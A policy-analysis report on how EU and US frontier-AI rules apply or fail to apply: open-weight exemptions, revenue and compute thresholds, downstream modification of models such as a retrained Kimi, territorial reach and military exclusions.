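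Theft is still possible when a company knows who its users are, though fewer access points may make it harder. Knowing the users also doesn't affect the risk of unseen acceleration, since a company with perfectly loyal staff could still advance far beyond what the public knows. Whether that is harmful depends on what the company does with its lead.

### Who the evidence comes from

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He acknowledges that AI companies rarely share this kind of data. OpenAI had released its own trend the month before. Such trends make companies easier to compare, but they leave out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn much of what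 makes them useful as agents.

Both companies have reasons to publish evidence of rapid progress, since it supports the case for regulation and may also impress investors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its September figures as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown the same month, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The figures may still be accurate, but the companies chose what to measure and when to publish it.

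METR provides the best check on them, though a limited one. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that material, much of which METR described as open to several readings.

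AI companies are voluntarily giving more outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would take part in a pilot, with procedures for resolving disputes and publishing results.

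The detailed figures on research use come from only these two companies. Google and Meta let METR study their internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, and xAI and Z.ai took part in the 2025 survey, but neither exercise measured how much AI speeds up the companies' research. A company's silence doesn't show whether it has a model far ahead of its products.

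## Exemptions for openly released models

A company avoids the duties that begin at release if it keeps a model in-house. It may also avoid some of them if it publishes the model's weights, because several regimes apply lighter rules to openly released models.

### Open weights, open-source licences and free access

The word "open" has several meanings, and laws attach exemptions to different ones. Anyone can download a model with open weights, though the licence may limit what they do with it. An open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and redistribute the model. Free access means only that people pay nothing, as with the free version of ChatGPT, whose weights OpenAI keeps on its own servers.

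The EU's exemptions apply only to models that people can use, alter and distribute without commercial restrictions, according to the trade site PPC Land. Meta's Llama models have open weights, but their licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so models under a licence like this would probably not qualify.

| Type of release | EU relief for general-purpose models | US federal testing framework | California SB 53 |
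|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights, open-source licence, no payment | Yes, unless the model has systemic risk | Exempt | No exemption |
| Public weights, licence restricts commercial use | No | Apparently exempt | No exemption |
| Free to use, private weights | No | Not exempt | No exemption |

SB 53 does not exempt openly released models, because its definition of deployment includes letting outsiders copy a model. A developer that releases a frontier model's weights must publish the same transparency report as one that sells access.

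### The EU's exemptions

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exclusion does not cover high-risk systems, systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50, or practices that Article 5 bans, such as social scoring.

Those transparency rules require providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot and to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, so most open generative systems still have some duties. An open-source program that forecasts a shop's sales would have none.

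General-purpose models have a separate exemption under Article 53(2). To qualify, a provider must release the model under an open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. The provider then does not have to prepare technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. Under Article 54(6), a qualifying provider outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Every provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

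A provider can lose this relief by making money from the model. PPC Land reports that monetisation includes charging for commercial use under a second licence and collecting personal data in return for access, unless the provider needs the data strictly for security. Article 53(2) does not mention money. The condition comes from Recital 103 and the Commission's guidelines, so a provider could argue that a recital cannot add to an article. Providers could make the same argument against the Commission's approach to in-house use.

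The exemption also ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations under an open-source licence. It must produce only the copyright policy and the training summary. If it starts charging businesses for a licence, it must also prepare the documentation. If its next model takes 2 × 10^25 operations to train, it must also meet the heavier duties in Article 55, even if it gives the model away.

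### The US federal testing framework

The White House exemption depends on a model having open weights and still applies if the model becomes more capable. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 4 August, reported that makers of closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities would voluntarily submit them for government testing before release, while US developers of open models, such as Nvidia, would be exempt. The framework seemed most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. Axios adds that, under the framework's express terms, it cannot be read as restricting open models after their release.

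For closed models, the federal framework could restrict a company's use of its own model while the government reviews it, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. During the review of up to 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit employees' access. The state laws impose no such restrictions. But the federal restrictions would begin only when a company submitted a model, and since officials want models that are nearly ready for release, staff might already have used it for months.

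The scheme may be less voluntary than it appears. Ramkumar reports that industry executives consider it risky to skip the review, particularly if someone later raises safety concerns. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. Developers of open models are not subject to the review or the pressure to accept it.

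Much of the criticism concerns secrecy. The June executive order classified the threshold for coverage and allowed officials to share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the framework itself, but a White House official told Axios that the government had no obligation to broadcast unclassified material to everyone.

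Companies outside the August meetings therefore could not check whether the framework covered them. Nolan reports that even some companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, objected to what he called a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

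*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework's text. They argued that secrecy favours the largest companies because officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

The White House announced a further executive order and an accord with industry on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). But the August framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models the framework covers among the matters still unclear.

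Officials may also narrow the exemption. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wired* story, reports that a White House official expected the framework to cover open models within months. The test would be whether a model matched the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos class or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Capability would then be the trigger for both open and closed models, though officials would still have to define it. In September, one person familiar with the framework told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

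### What a developer can do after release

The developer of a closed model can correct a mistake by adding a filter, blocking a customer or withdrawing the model. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, its developer can't do any of this to their copies. Taking down the original files only prevents downloads from the page that hosted them.

Some legal powers depend on control that developers give up when they release a model openly. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The provider of an open model could comply by removing its own files, but thousands of copies might remain in use.

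Incident reporting has a similar weakness. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the developer of an open model has no logs of its use on other people's computers. The developer might learn of an attack from the news, but only if someone had identified the model. The clause on unauthorised access to weights also has little purpose when anyone may download them.

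Testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one because it is the last chance to act on a bad result. Recital 112 of the EU AI Act describes early notification as especially important for open-source models with systemic risk, because compliance may be harder to secure after release. The White House framework, by contrast, offers pre-release testing only for models that their developers could still withdraw.

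### When someone who alters a model becomes its provider

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. The Commission's guidelines call a company that does this a downstream modifier. They treat it as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Since that is hard to judge, the guidelines add a numerical indicator, which is met if the modification used more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

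Published accounts differ on how firm the one-third threshold is. Slaughter and May and Orrick call it an "indicative criterion", and the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025) reports that the Commission will judge significance case by case. But the European Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one-third. A small but dangerous change could make someone a provider only if the threshold is an indicator rather than a strict limit.

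The first reading fits the guidelines better, because they describe the number as indicative and set a test based on the model's characteristics. People who modify models will probably still rely on the number. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that businesses making only small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all of a provider's obligations.

The one-third rule lets people who modify the largest models use the most computation before they exceed the threshold. A modifier can use up to 10^24 operations if the original model took 3 × 10^24, and up to 10^26 if it took 3 × 10^26. The second figure is ten times the level at which the Act presumes that a new model has systemic risk.

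A company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to alter a model originally trained with 3 × 10^25 is presumably not a provider, because it used only one-sixth of the original compute. A company that trains its own general-purpose model from scratch with 2 × 10^23 operations has the basic duties, although it used one twenty-fifth as much compute as the first company and its model is probably much weaker.

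If the modifier cannot be expected to know or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. For a model with systemic risk, that limit is one-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, according to Freshfields. The company that spent 5 × 10^24 operations would exceed this limit and become a provider, though it would not have become one if the original developer had published its compute figure.

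Several companies could modify a model in turn and together add more than a third of the original training compute, without any one of them reaching a third. For example, if five companies each added 10%, the final model would have received 50% more training. The Commission could still find that one of them had made a significant change, but it would have to establish which one.

Orrick explains that even when modifying a model makes a company a provider, its duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own training data and methods, not those of the original developer.

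### A retrained Kimi model

Nolan counts the open-weight releases of Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, among those that worry Washington most. In a hypothetical case, Moonshot removes cyberattack material from a new Kimi model's training data to limit misuse, then publishes the weights. The new model scores 80% on a hacking test, compared with 90% without the filtering and 30% for the previous Kimi model.

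Removing harmful material from a model's training data may protect against misuse for longer than training the model to refuse requests, because someone has to teach it the missing knowledge again. But anyone with the weights can try to do that. For example, a programmer in Lyon could train the model on a billion tokens (fragments of words) of working attack code and publish the result under an open-source licence.

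By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If the model uses 50 billion parameters to process each token, the programmer needs 6 × (5 × 10^10) × 10^9, or 3 × 10^20, operations to train it on a billion tokens. If Moonshot used 3 × 10^25 operations, a figure chosen only for illustration, the one-third limit would be 10^25, more than 33,000 times what the programmer used. The programmer would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach it.

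The programmer is therefore presumably not a provider under the EU's rules for models. The Commission could argue that restoring the model's hacking skills significantly changed its systemic risk, but it would have to depart from the number in its own FAQ. It might also struggle to show that recovering up to 10 percentage points was significant when the downloaded model already scored 80%.

If the programmer also published an automated hacking tool built on the model, the Act's open-source exclusion would exempt the tool from the rules for systems, except possibly the transparency rules. The exclusion would apply because hacking tools are not among the Act's listed high-risk uses.

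Moonshot has more duties than the programmer. At the assumed amount of training compute, its model counts as having systemic risk, so Moonshot gets no open-source relief. Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's use, arguably including the risk that someone will undo its data filtering. This duty covers the model Moonshot released, but Moonshot cannot control the programmer's copy. It would not have to assess hacking risk if the training had taken less than 10^25 operations, the Commission had not designated the model as having systemic risk, and Moonshot qualified for the open-source relief.

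On these figures, US rules would bind neither of them. SB 53 applies only to developers that have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so the programmer could not become a frontier developer by altering someone else's model. The federal framework exempts open models and was not designed for Chinese ones. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Qwen is Alibaba's family of models).

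California's vetoed SB 1047 took another approach for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Someone who modified such a model would have become responsible as a developer only after using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. Below that level, the modified model would still have counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that it did not cause critical harm. Every modified model would therefore have had a responsible developer, but developers that published their weights would have been responsible for models modified by people they could not supervise.

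Criminal liability depends on intent, not on the amount of compute used. Anyone who deliberately used the altered model to break into a computer would commit an offence in France or the United States. The programmer could also be liable before any attack. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalise distributing software designed or adapted primarily for hacking, if the distributor intends it to be used for that. A programmer who published the model for security research would have a defence, and prosecutors would have to disprove it.

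Rules for modifiers would also address only a small part of the risk in this example. Retraining could restore the 10 points that Moonshot's filtering removed, but the model Moonshot itself published was already 50 points above its predecessor.

### Whether openness justifies an exemption

Open weights allow scrutiny that closed models do not, because researchers can examine a model's internal computations, repeat each other's tests and publish their findings without the developer's permission. METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, depended on access the company granted and evidence it redacted. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that openness can make evaluation easier, but argues that making a model downloadable does not remove its risk.

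Open models also give businesses an alternative to a few large suppliers, often at a lower price, and let small developers build on models they could not afford to train. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration exempted open models to encourage American competitors to Chinese ones. The previous administration also favoured openness. Its Commerce Department found no need "right now" for restrictions on making powerful AI systems widely available, in a July 2024 report covered by Fortune (2024).

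It is unclear whether the federal exemption helps the companies it is meant to help. Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government has tested them. According to 凤凰网科技, some administration officials share this worry but also fear that testing of up to 30 days would slow open development.

Critics reply that an exemption based on how a developer shares its model ignores what the model can do. The August framework would treat two US models with the same hacking scores differently if one developer published its model's weights, even though that developer could no longer withdraw the model. The EU largely avoids this problem by denying its relief to models that pose systemic risk, but it relies on training compute to identify them.

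Requiring a test before release would preserve several of the benefits of openness. Outside researchers could still scrutinize the model, starting a month later, and a threshold set at the level of Mythos or GPT-5.6 would exempt nearly all small developers. The argument from competition is harder to answer. If Washington required American open developers to wait for a test while Moonshot, a Chinese developer, could publish immediately, users who wanted the newest open model could download Moonshot's.

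## Commercial activity, revenue and computing power as conditions of coverage

A model can be exempt for reasons other than how its developer shares it. In the EU, the rules cover a model only if it is supplied commercially. In California, New York and Illinois, most duties apply only to companies with large revenues. In the EU and all three states, coverage also depends on how much computing power went into training the model.

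### Commercial activity in EU law

Under Article 3(10) of the EU AI Act, a provider makes a general-purpose model available by supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, so giving a model away does not keep it outside the Act. The Act does not define commercial activity, so Pistillo relies on the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, which explains the phrase as providing goods in a business-related context.

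The same wording applies to ordinary goods. EDANA (2026), the trade association for makers of nonwoven fabrics, repeats it in guidance on general product safety. It adds that supply includes any offer, such as an advertising campaign, that could lead to the actual supply of a finished product. If a court applied this to AI, a company that advertised a fully trained model to European businesses in March and gave them access in May might have placed it on the market in March.

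Non-profit bodies can also carry out commercial activities. Under the Blue Guide, authorities decide case by case whether one does so, considering how regularly it supplies the product, the product's characteristics and the body's intentions.

Suppose a university trains a language model with 3 × 10^23 operations, which is above the level at which the European Commission normally treats such a model as general-purpose. It uploads the weights once, alongside a paper, so that other researchers can repeat its experiments. This is probably not a commercial activity, because the university supplies the model once and for research. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines gives this reading some support. When the Commission changed its draft threshold for general-purpose models, it set aside several small models that non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, because it considered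 them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. But the footnote only explains the choice of threshold and does not exempt universities. If the university began selling companies a version with technical support and regular updates, the activity would probably become commercial.

A charity could be covered even if it never charged anyone. For example, a donor-funded charity might train a general-purpose model and offer it free to clinics across the EU as a medical chatbot. If it released a new version every three months and intended clinics to rely on it, it would be regularly supplying a finished product to professional users, which looks much like business.

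The charity would have a better argument under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive if it published the chatbot as open-source software. Pistillo cites a recital under which free and open-source software from non-profit organisations generally falls outside a business context. This exception does not apply if the organisation supplies the software for a price, or in exchange for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. The AI Act's definition has no similar exception for non-profit open-source software.

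An insurer that trains a general-purpose model only for use in its own business is plainly a commercial body, but it may not have supplied the model to anyone. Pistillo points to the EU's Deforestation Regulation, which defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. The Blue Guide, however, refers to *providing* goods, which implies a recipient.

The Blue Guide is probably the better authority here, because the AI Act is one of the product laws it helps explain. The Deforestation Regulation aims instead to stop businesses from using commodities grown on cleared land, even for themselves. The insurer's own use of its model therefore probably does not by itself bring the model within the Act. If the model decided customers' claims, however, the Commission would treat it as placed on the market, because those decisions affect people's rights.

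### The revenue line in the state laws

The three state laws do not require a commercial purpose, so a charity that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer. Most of the laws' duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The revenue threshold was a late addition to SB 53. In early July 2025, the bill covered any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Later that month, *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September, legislators had raised the threshold to $500 million. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

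Under the July proposal, a company with less than $100 million in revenue would have had no duties, because the duties applied only to "large developers". The September version raised the revenue threshold but also gave smaller frontier developers a shorter set of duties. As a result, a company with $40 million in revenue has more duties under the enacted law than it would have had under the July proposal, while a company with $300 million has far fewer.

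| Duty of a frontier developer under SB 53 | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short transparency report when releasing a frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
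| Respect legal protections for safety staff who report dangers or violations | Yes | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of in-house risk assessments | No | Yes |

Because the laws count affiliates' revenue, a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its models into a small subsidiary. But the laws use the previous year's revenue, which gives a fast-growing company extra time. A company whose revenue rose from $200 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028.

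### A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell

Revenue measures what a company sells, which may have little to do with what it can spend on research. Suppose a laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells nothing. The $3 billion does not count as revenue. Even if interest counted, a 4% annual return on that money would produce only $120 million. The laboratory would need $12.5 billion in the bank to reach $500 million from interest alone.

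This laboratory would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so only the first four duties in the table could apply. It would not have to produce a transparency report until it released a model. New York and Illinois require only large developers to register, so officials might not know that the laboratory had trained a frontier model.

The closest real example is Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, and had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. It still had no product at the end of that year, so it fitted the description on revenue. Whether it was a frontier developer depended on the size of its largest training run, and a private company with no released model does not have to publish that figure. If it began selling a product, it would not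 become a large frontier developer until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests instead a trigger based on a company's annual spending on AI research or computing, which would cover a laboratory like this one.

California's legislators had considered that smaller companies might be dangerous. The July bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer, but covering developers with fewer resources would have required a new law. If the Attorney General found that those developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the office would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature. Legislators later replaced the Attorney General's power to change the definition with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

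### The compute lines and a worked estimate

The EU's line for systemic risk is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the states' 10^26.

The European Commission's guidelines express the rule of thumb from the Kimi example, which applies to many language models, as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

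A model with 200 billion parameters, or 2 × 10^11, might train on 50 trillion tokens, or 5 × 10^13. Its training compute would be:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

This is six times the EU threshold but three-fifths of California's. A developer that released the model in both places would have to assess and reduce systemic risks under EU law, but the model would not count as a frontier model under California law. With the same number of parameters, the model would need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

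The formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A model reported at 6 × 10^25 would still fall between the two thresholds with an error of that size in either direction. But a developer that reported 9 × 10^24 might have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

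The EU threshold creates a presumption, so a provider whose model is above it can argue that the model does not match the most advanced models and should not carry the heavier duties. The provider must supply the evidence, and the duties continue while the Commission considers it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. In the state laws, the 10^26 threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. A developer whose model is above it cannot avoid coverage by showing that the model is weak, and the California and Illinois acts give no official a general power to extend coverage to a dangerous model below it.

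### What counts as training

Later training counts toward the total in both systems. If the developer of the example model added 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model in California, even if the developer had released the original version a year earlier.

In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated that developers used 10% to 20% of total compute after the initial training run, and reported that many observers expected this share to rise. At 20%, the example model's total would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations, still below the state threshold.

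Ball and Ramakrishnan also list questions that any compute rule has to answer, such as whether to count the compute used when a developer has one model write training data for another, restarts a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, or tries a technique that does not work. They worry that different states will give different answers, and that companies will choose whichever counting method keeps them below the threshold.

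The European Commission answered several of these questions 11 days later. If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the developer must count the computing used to generate all of that data, including any it discarded. A developer that generated 100 samples and kept the best ten would count the computing for all 100. It does not have to count safety tests or failed experiments in generating data. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data or failed experiments, so a developer could reach different totals for the same model under the EU and California rules.

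The Commission's guidelines exclude computing that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory projects that lead to a more efficient training method. Automated research makes this exclusion harder to apply. If AI agents run the experiments, interpret the results and rewrite the training code, humans may not have learned the lessons. The exclusion would then arguably not apply, and a company might have to count a large amount of research computing. The guidelines do not address this case.

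### Why training compute is becoming a weaker measure

Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's output, can produce a capable model with relatively little computing. Suppose the model in the worked example writes 10 trillion tokens of training text for a new model with 20 billion parameters. Training the new model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Writing the text takes about another 4 × 10^24, which the Commission's guidelines count if the text stays private. The total is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the EU line, because the guidelines exclude the 6 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model.

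If the same company made both models, the Commission might still apply the heavier duties to the smaller one. Its guidelines treat a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life, and mention distillation as a technique that makes the boundary hard to draw. The Commission could not make that argument if a different company had distilled the smaller model. In either case, the state laws would not cover the smaller model as a frontier model.

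Better algorithms weaken the measure more gradually. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that improved data, model designs and training techniques can raise a model's capabilities without more computing. If, for illustration, the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a capability that took 2 × 10^26 operations to reach in 2026 would take 5 × 10^25 in 2028. A developer could then match a model once covered by California's SB 53 without having any obligations under that law.

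Developers can also improve results by using more computing when they run a model. An early example was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which performed better on many tasks when it had longer to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Two customers could get quite different capabilities from the same model, depending on how much reasoning they paid for, but neither the EU nor the state thresholds count the computing that customers use to run a finished model.

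A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many models. As chips become cheaper, training runs that only the leading companies could once afford become common, and regulators may spend their time on models that are no longer unusual. To avoid this, SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training compute also cost more than $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million chip-hours if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. That run would cost about $111 million at $4 per chip-hour but only $56 million at $2, in which case the bill would not have covered the model.

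### How many models cross each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used estimates from Epoch AI to count about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 operations in April 2025, including two above 10^26. The Epoch figures that CSIS reported for May 2026 imply about 18 above 10^25, including three above 10^26. A model's training compute cannot fall, so the lower total probably comes from differences in how the counts were made, such as which models and estimates they included. The two counts therefore can't be used to measure how quickly the total grew over that year.

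*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that the number of released models above 10^25 will grow rapidly, to a median estimate of 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the median is 81 and the interval is 45 to 148. If this is right, the compute threshold in SB 53 will exclude far fewer models than it does now, and limiting the law to a few companies will depend more on the revenue threshold.

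EU governments have asked the Commission to revise its threshold for "systemic" AI models. France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But the Commission had not committed to a change by April 2026, when *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months.

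If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, about 15 of the 18 models in the May 2026 count would lose the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission could still designate some of them, but it would have to justify each designation.

### The defence of bright lines and Newsom's objection

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can apply it themselves. A startup planning a training run of 10^24 operations knows before it buys the computing time that SB 53 will not apply. A test based on dangerous capabilities would be closer to the law's purpose, but every developer might have to run expensive evaluations to find out whether it was covered. The federal framework relies on a classified test of hacking skills, so companies cannot read the standard.

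*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) accepts that compute thresholds are imprecise but defends them as a way to select models for closer attention. On this view, a model above the threshold may be harmless, and further evaluation should establish whether it is. The argument is weaker in California for models below the threshold, because no official there can designate a dangerous one as covered.

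When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

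A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The two decisions are easier to reconcile if he was also concerned about how much each bill demanded. SB 1047 would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they do. Covering a harmless model by mistake therefore burdens its developer less under SB 53. But his objection that models below the threshold can also be dangerous applies to both bills.

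Lowering the computing threshold would not fully answer him either. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a model that only designs proteins, and the model proves very good at designing toxins. It would not be a foundation model under the state laws, because its developer did not design it for general output. The EU would probably not treat it as a general-purpose model, since the Commission's guidelines exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, however much computing their training took. In that case, the Commission could not designate it as having systemic risk, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

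## Location, government use and military use

A model large enough to be covered by a law may still fall outside it because of where the model is or who is using it. A developer can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and let staff use it from a third. The developer can also supply the model to an army, and several AI laws exclude military activities.

### Where a model has to be

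Article 2 of the EU AI Act has four main territorial triggers, which the July 2026 amendments left unchanged. All four can cover AI systems, but only one directly covers general-purpose models.

| Trigger | Whom it covers | AI systems | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing on the EU market | Providers anywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Putting into service in the EU, including for own use | Providers anywhere | Yes | Not directly |
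| Being established or located in the EU | Deployers | Yes | No |
| Use of the output in the EU | Providers and deployers outside the EU | Yes | No |

The output trigger has the widest reach because the system never has to enter the EU. Recital 22 gives the example of an EU company that hires a foreign contractor for work involving a high-risk system. The contractor uses the system abroad to process data from the EU, then sends back the results. Without this trigger, companies could avoid the Act by moving the work offshore.

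The article requires only that someone use the output in the EU, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. Suppose a consultancy in Toronto uses AI to write a report for a Canadian client, and the client forwards the report to its Madrid office. The article's wording covers the consultancy, but the consultancy could cite the recital and argue that it never intended the report to be used in the EU.

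The act passed by the New York State Legislature covers a frontier model only if it is developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. Kwon and Casper consider this a significant limitation. The requirement hardly matters for a widely released model, which will almost certainly have users in New York. But a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only in California has no duties under the act. Even one engineer running the model from Manhattan might bring it under the act, though the act does not specify whether a model operates where its servers are or where its user is.

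SB 53 has no specific language about activity within California (DLA Piper, 2025). This makes little difference to a company based in San Francisco, but it is unclear how far the law covers a developer in London or Seattle. California courts generally presume that state statutes do not govern conduct outside the state, so such a developer could argue that SB 53 does not apply to its in-house use.

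MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that New York's narrower wording could help the act survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how much states can burden interstate trade. The Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to a California law in 2023, upholding the state's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs. But those rules applied only to pork sold in California, while SB 53's in-house clauses do not require a sale anywhere.

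### Logging in from Europe

Suppose an American company runs an internal coding agent on servers in Oregon, and engineers at its Irish subsidiary log in from Dublin. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret use "in the Union". They could decide that the use takes place in Oregon, where the servers are, or in Dublin, where the engineers give instructions and read the answers.

Dublin seems the better answer. If the servers' location decided the matter, a company could avoid the own-use trigger by renting servers outside the EU. Recital 22 shows that legislators wanted to prevent this kind of avoidance.

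The question makes little difference for the agent as a system, because two other triggers apply. The Irish subsidiary is a deployer established in the EU, and its engineers use the output there.

The answer could determine whether the company has any duties for the model inside the agent. Pistillo's preferred argument for covering in-house models, based on Recital 97, works only if the company has put the agent into service. If the agent is for the company's own use, putting it into service means using it "in the Union". If a court decided that this use took place in Oregon, the argument would fail. The Act would still cover the agent, but the company could avoid the duties on systemic risk.

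A government can also restrict access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. As described, the directive would have blocked an Irish engineer in San Francisco but not an American in Dublin. Unlike most rules in AI laws, such a restriction can apply to a model before its release.

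### Military and national security use in the EU

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies regardless of who carries out these activities, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The Act also excludes foreign systems whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

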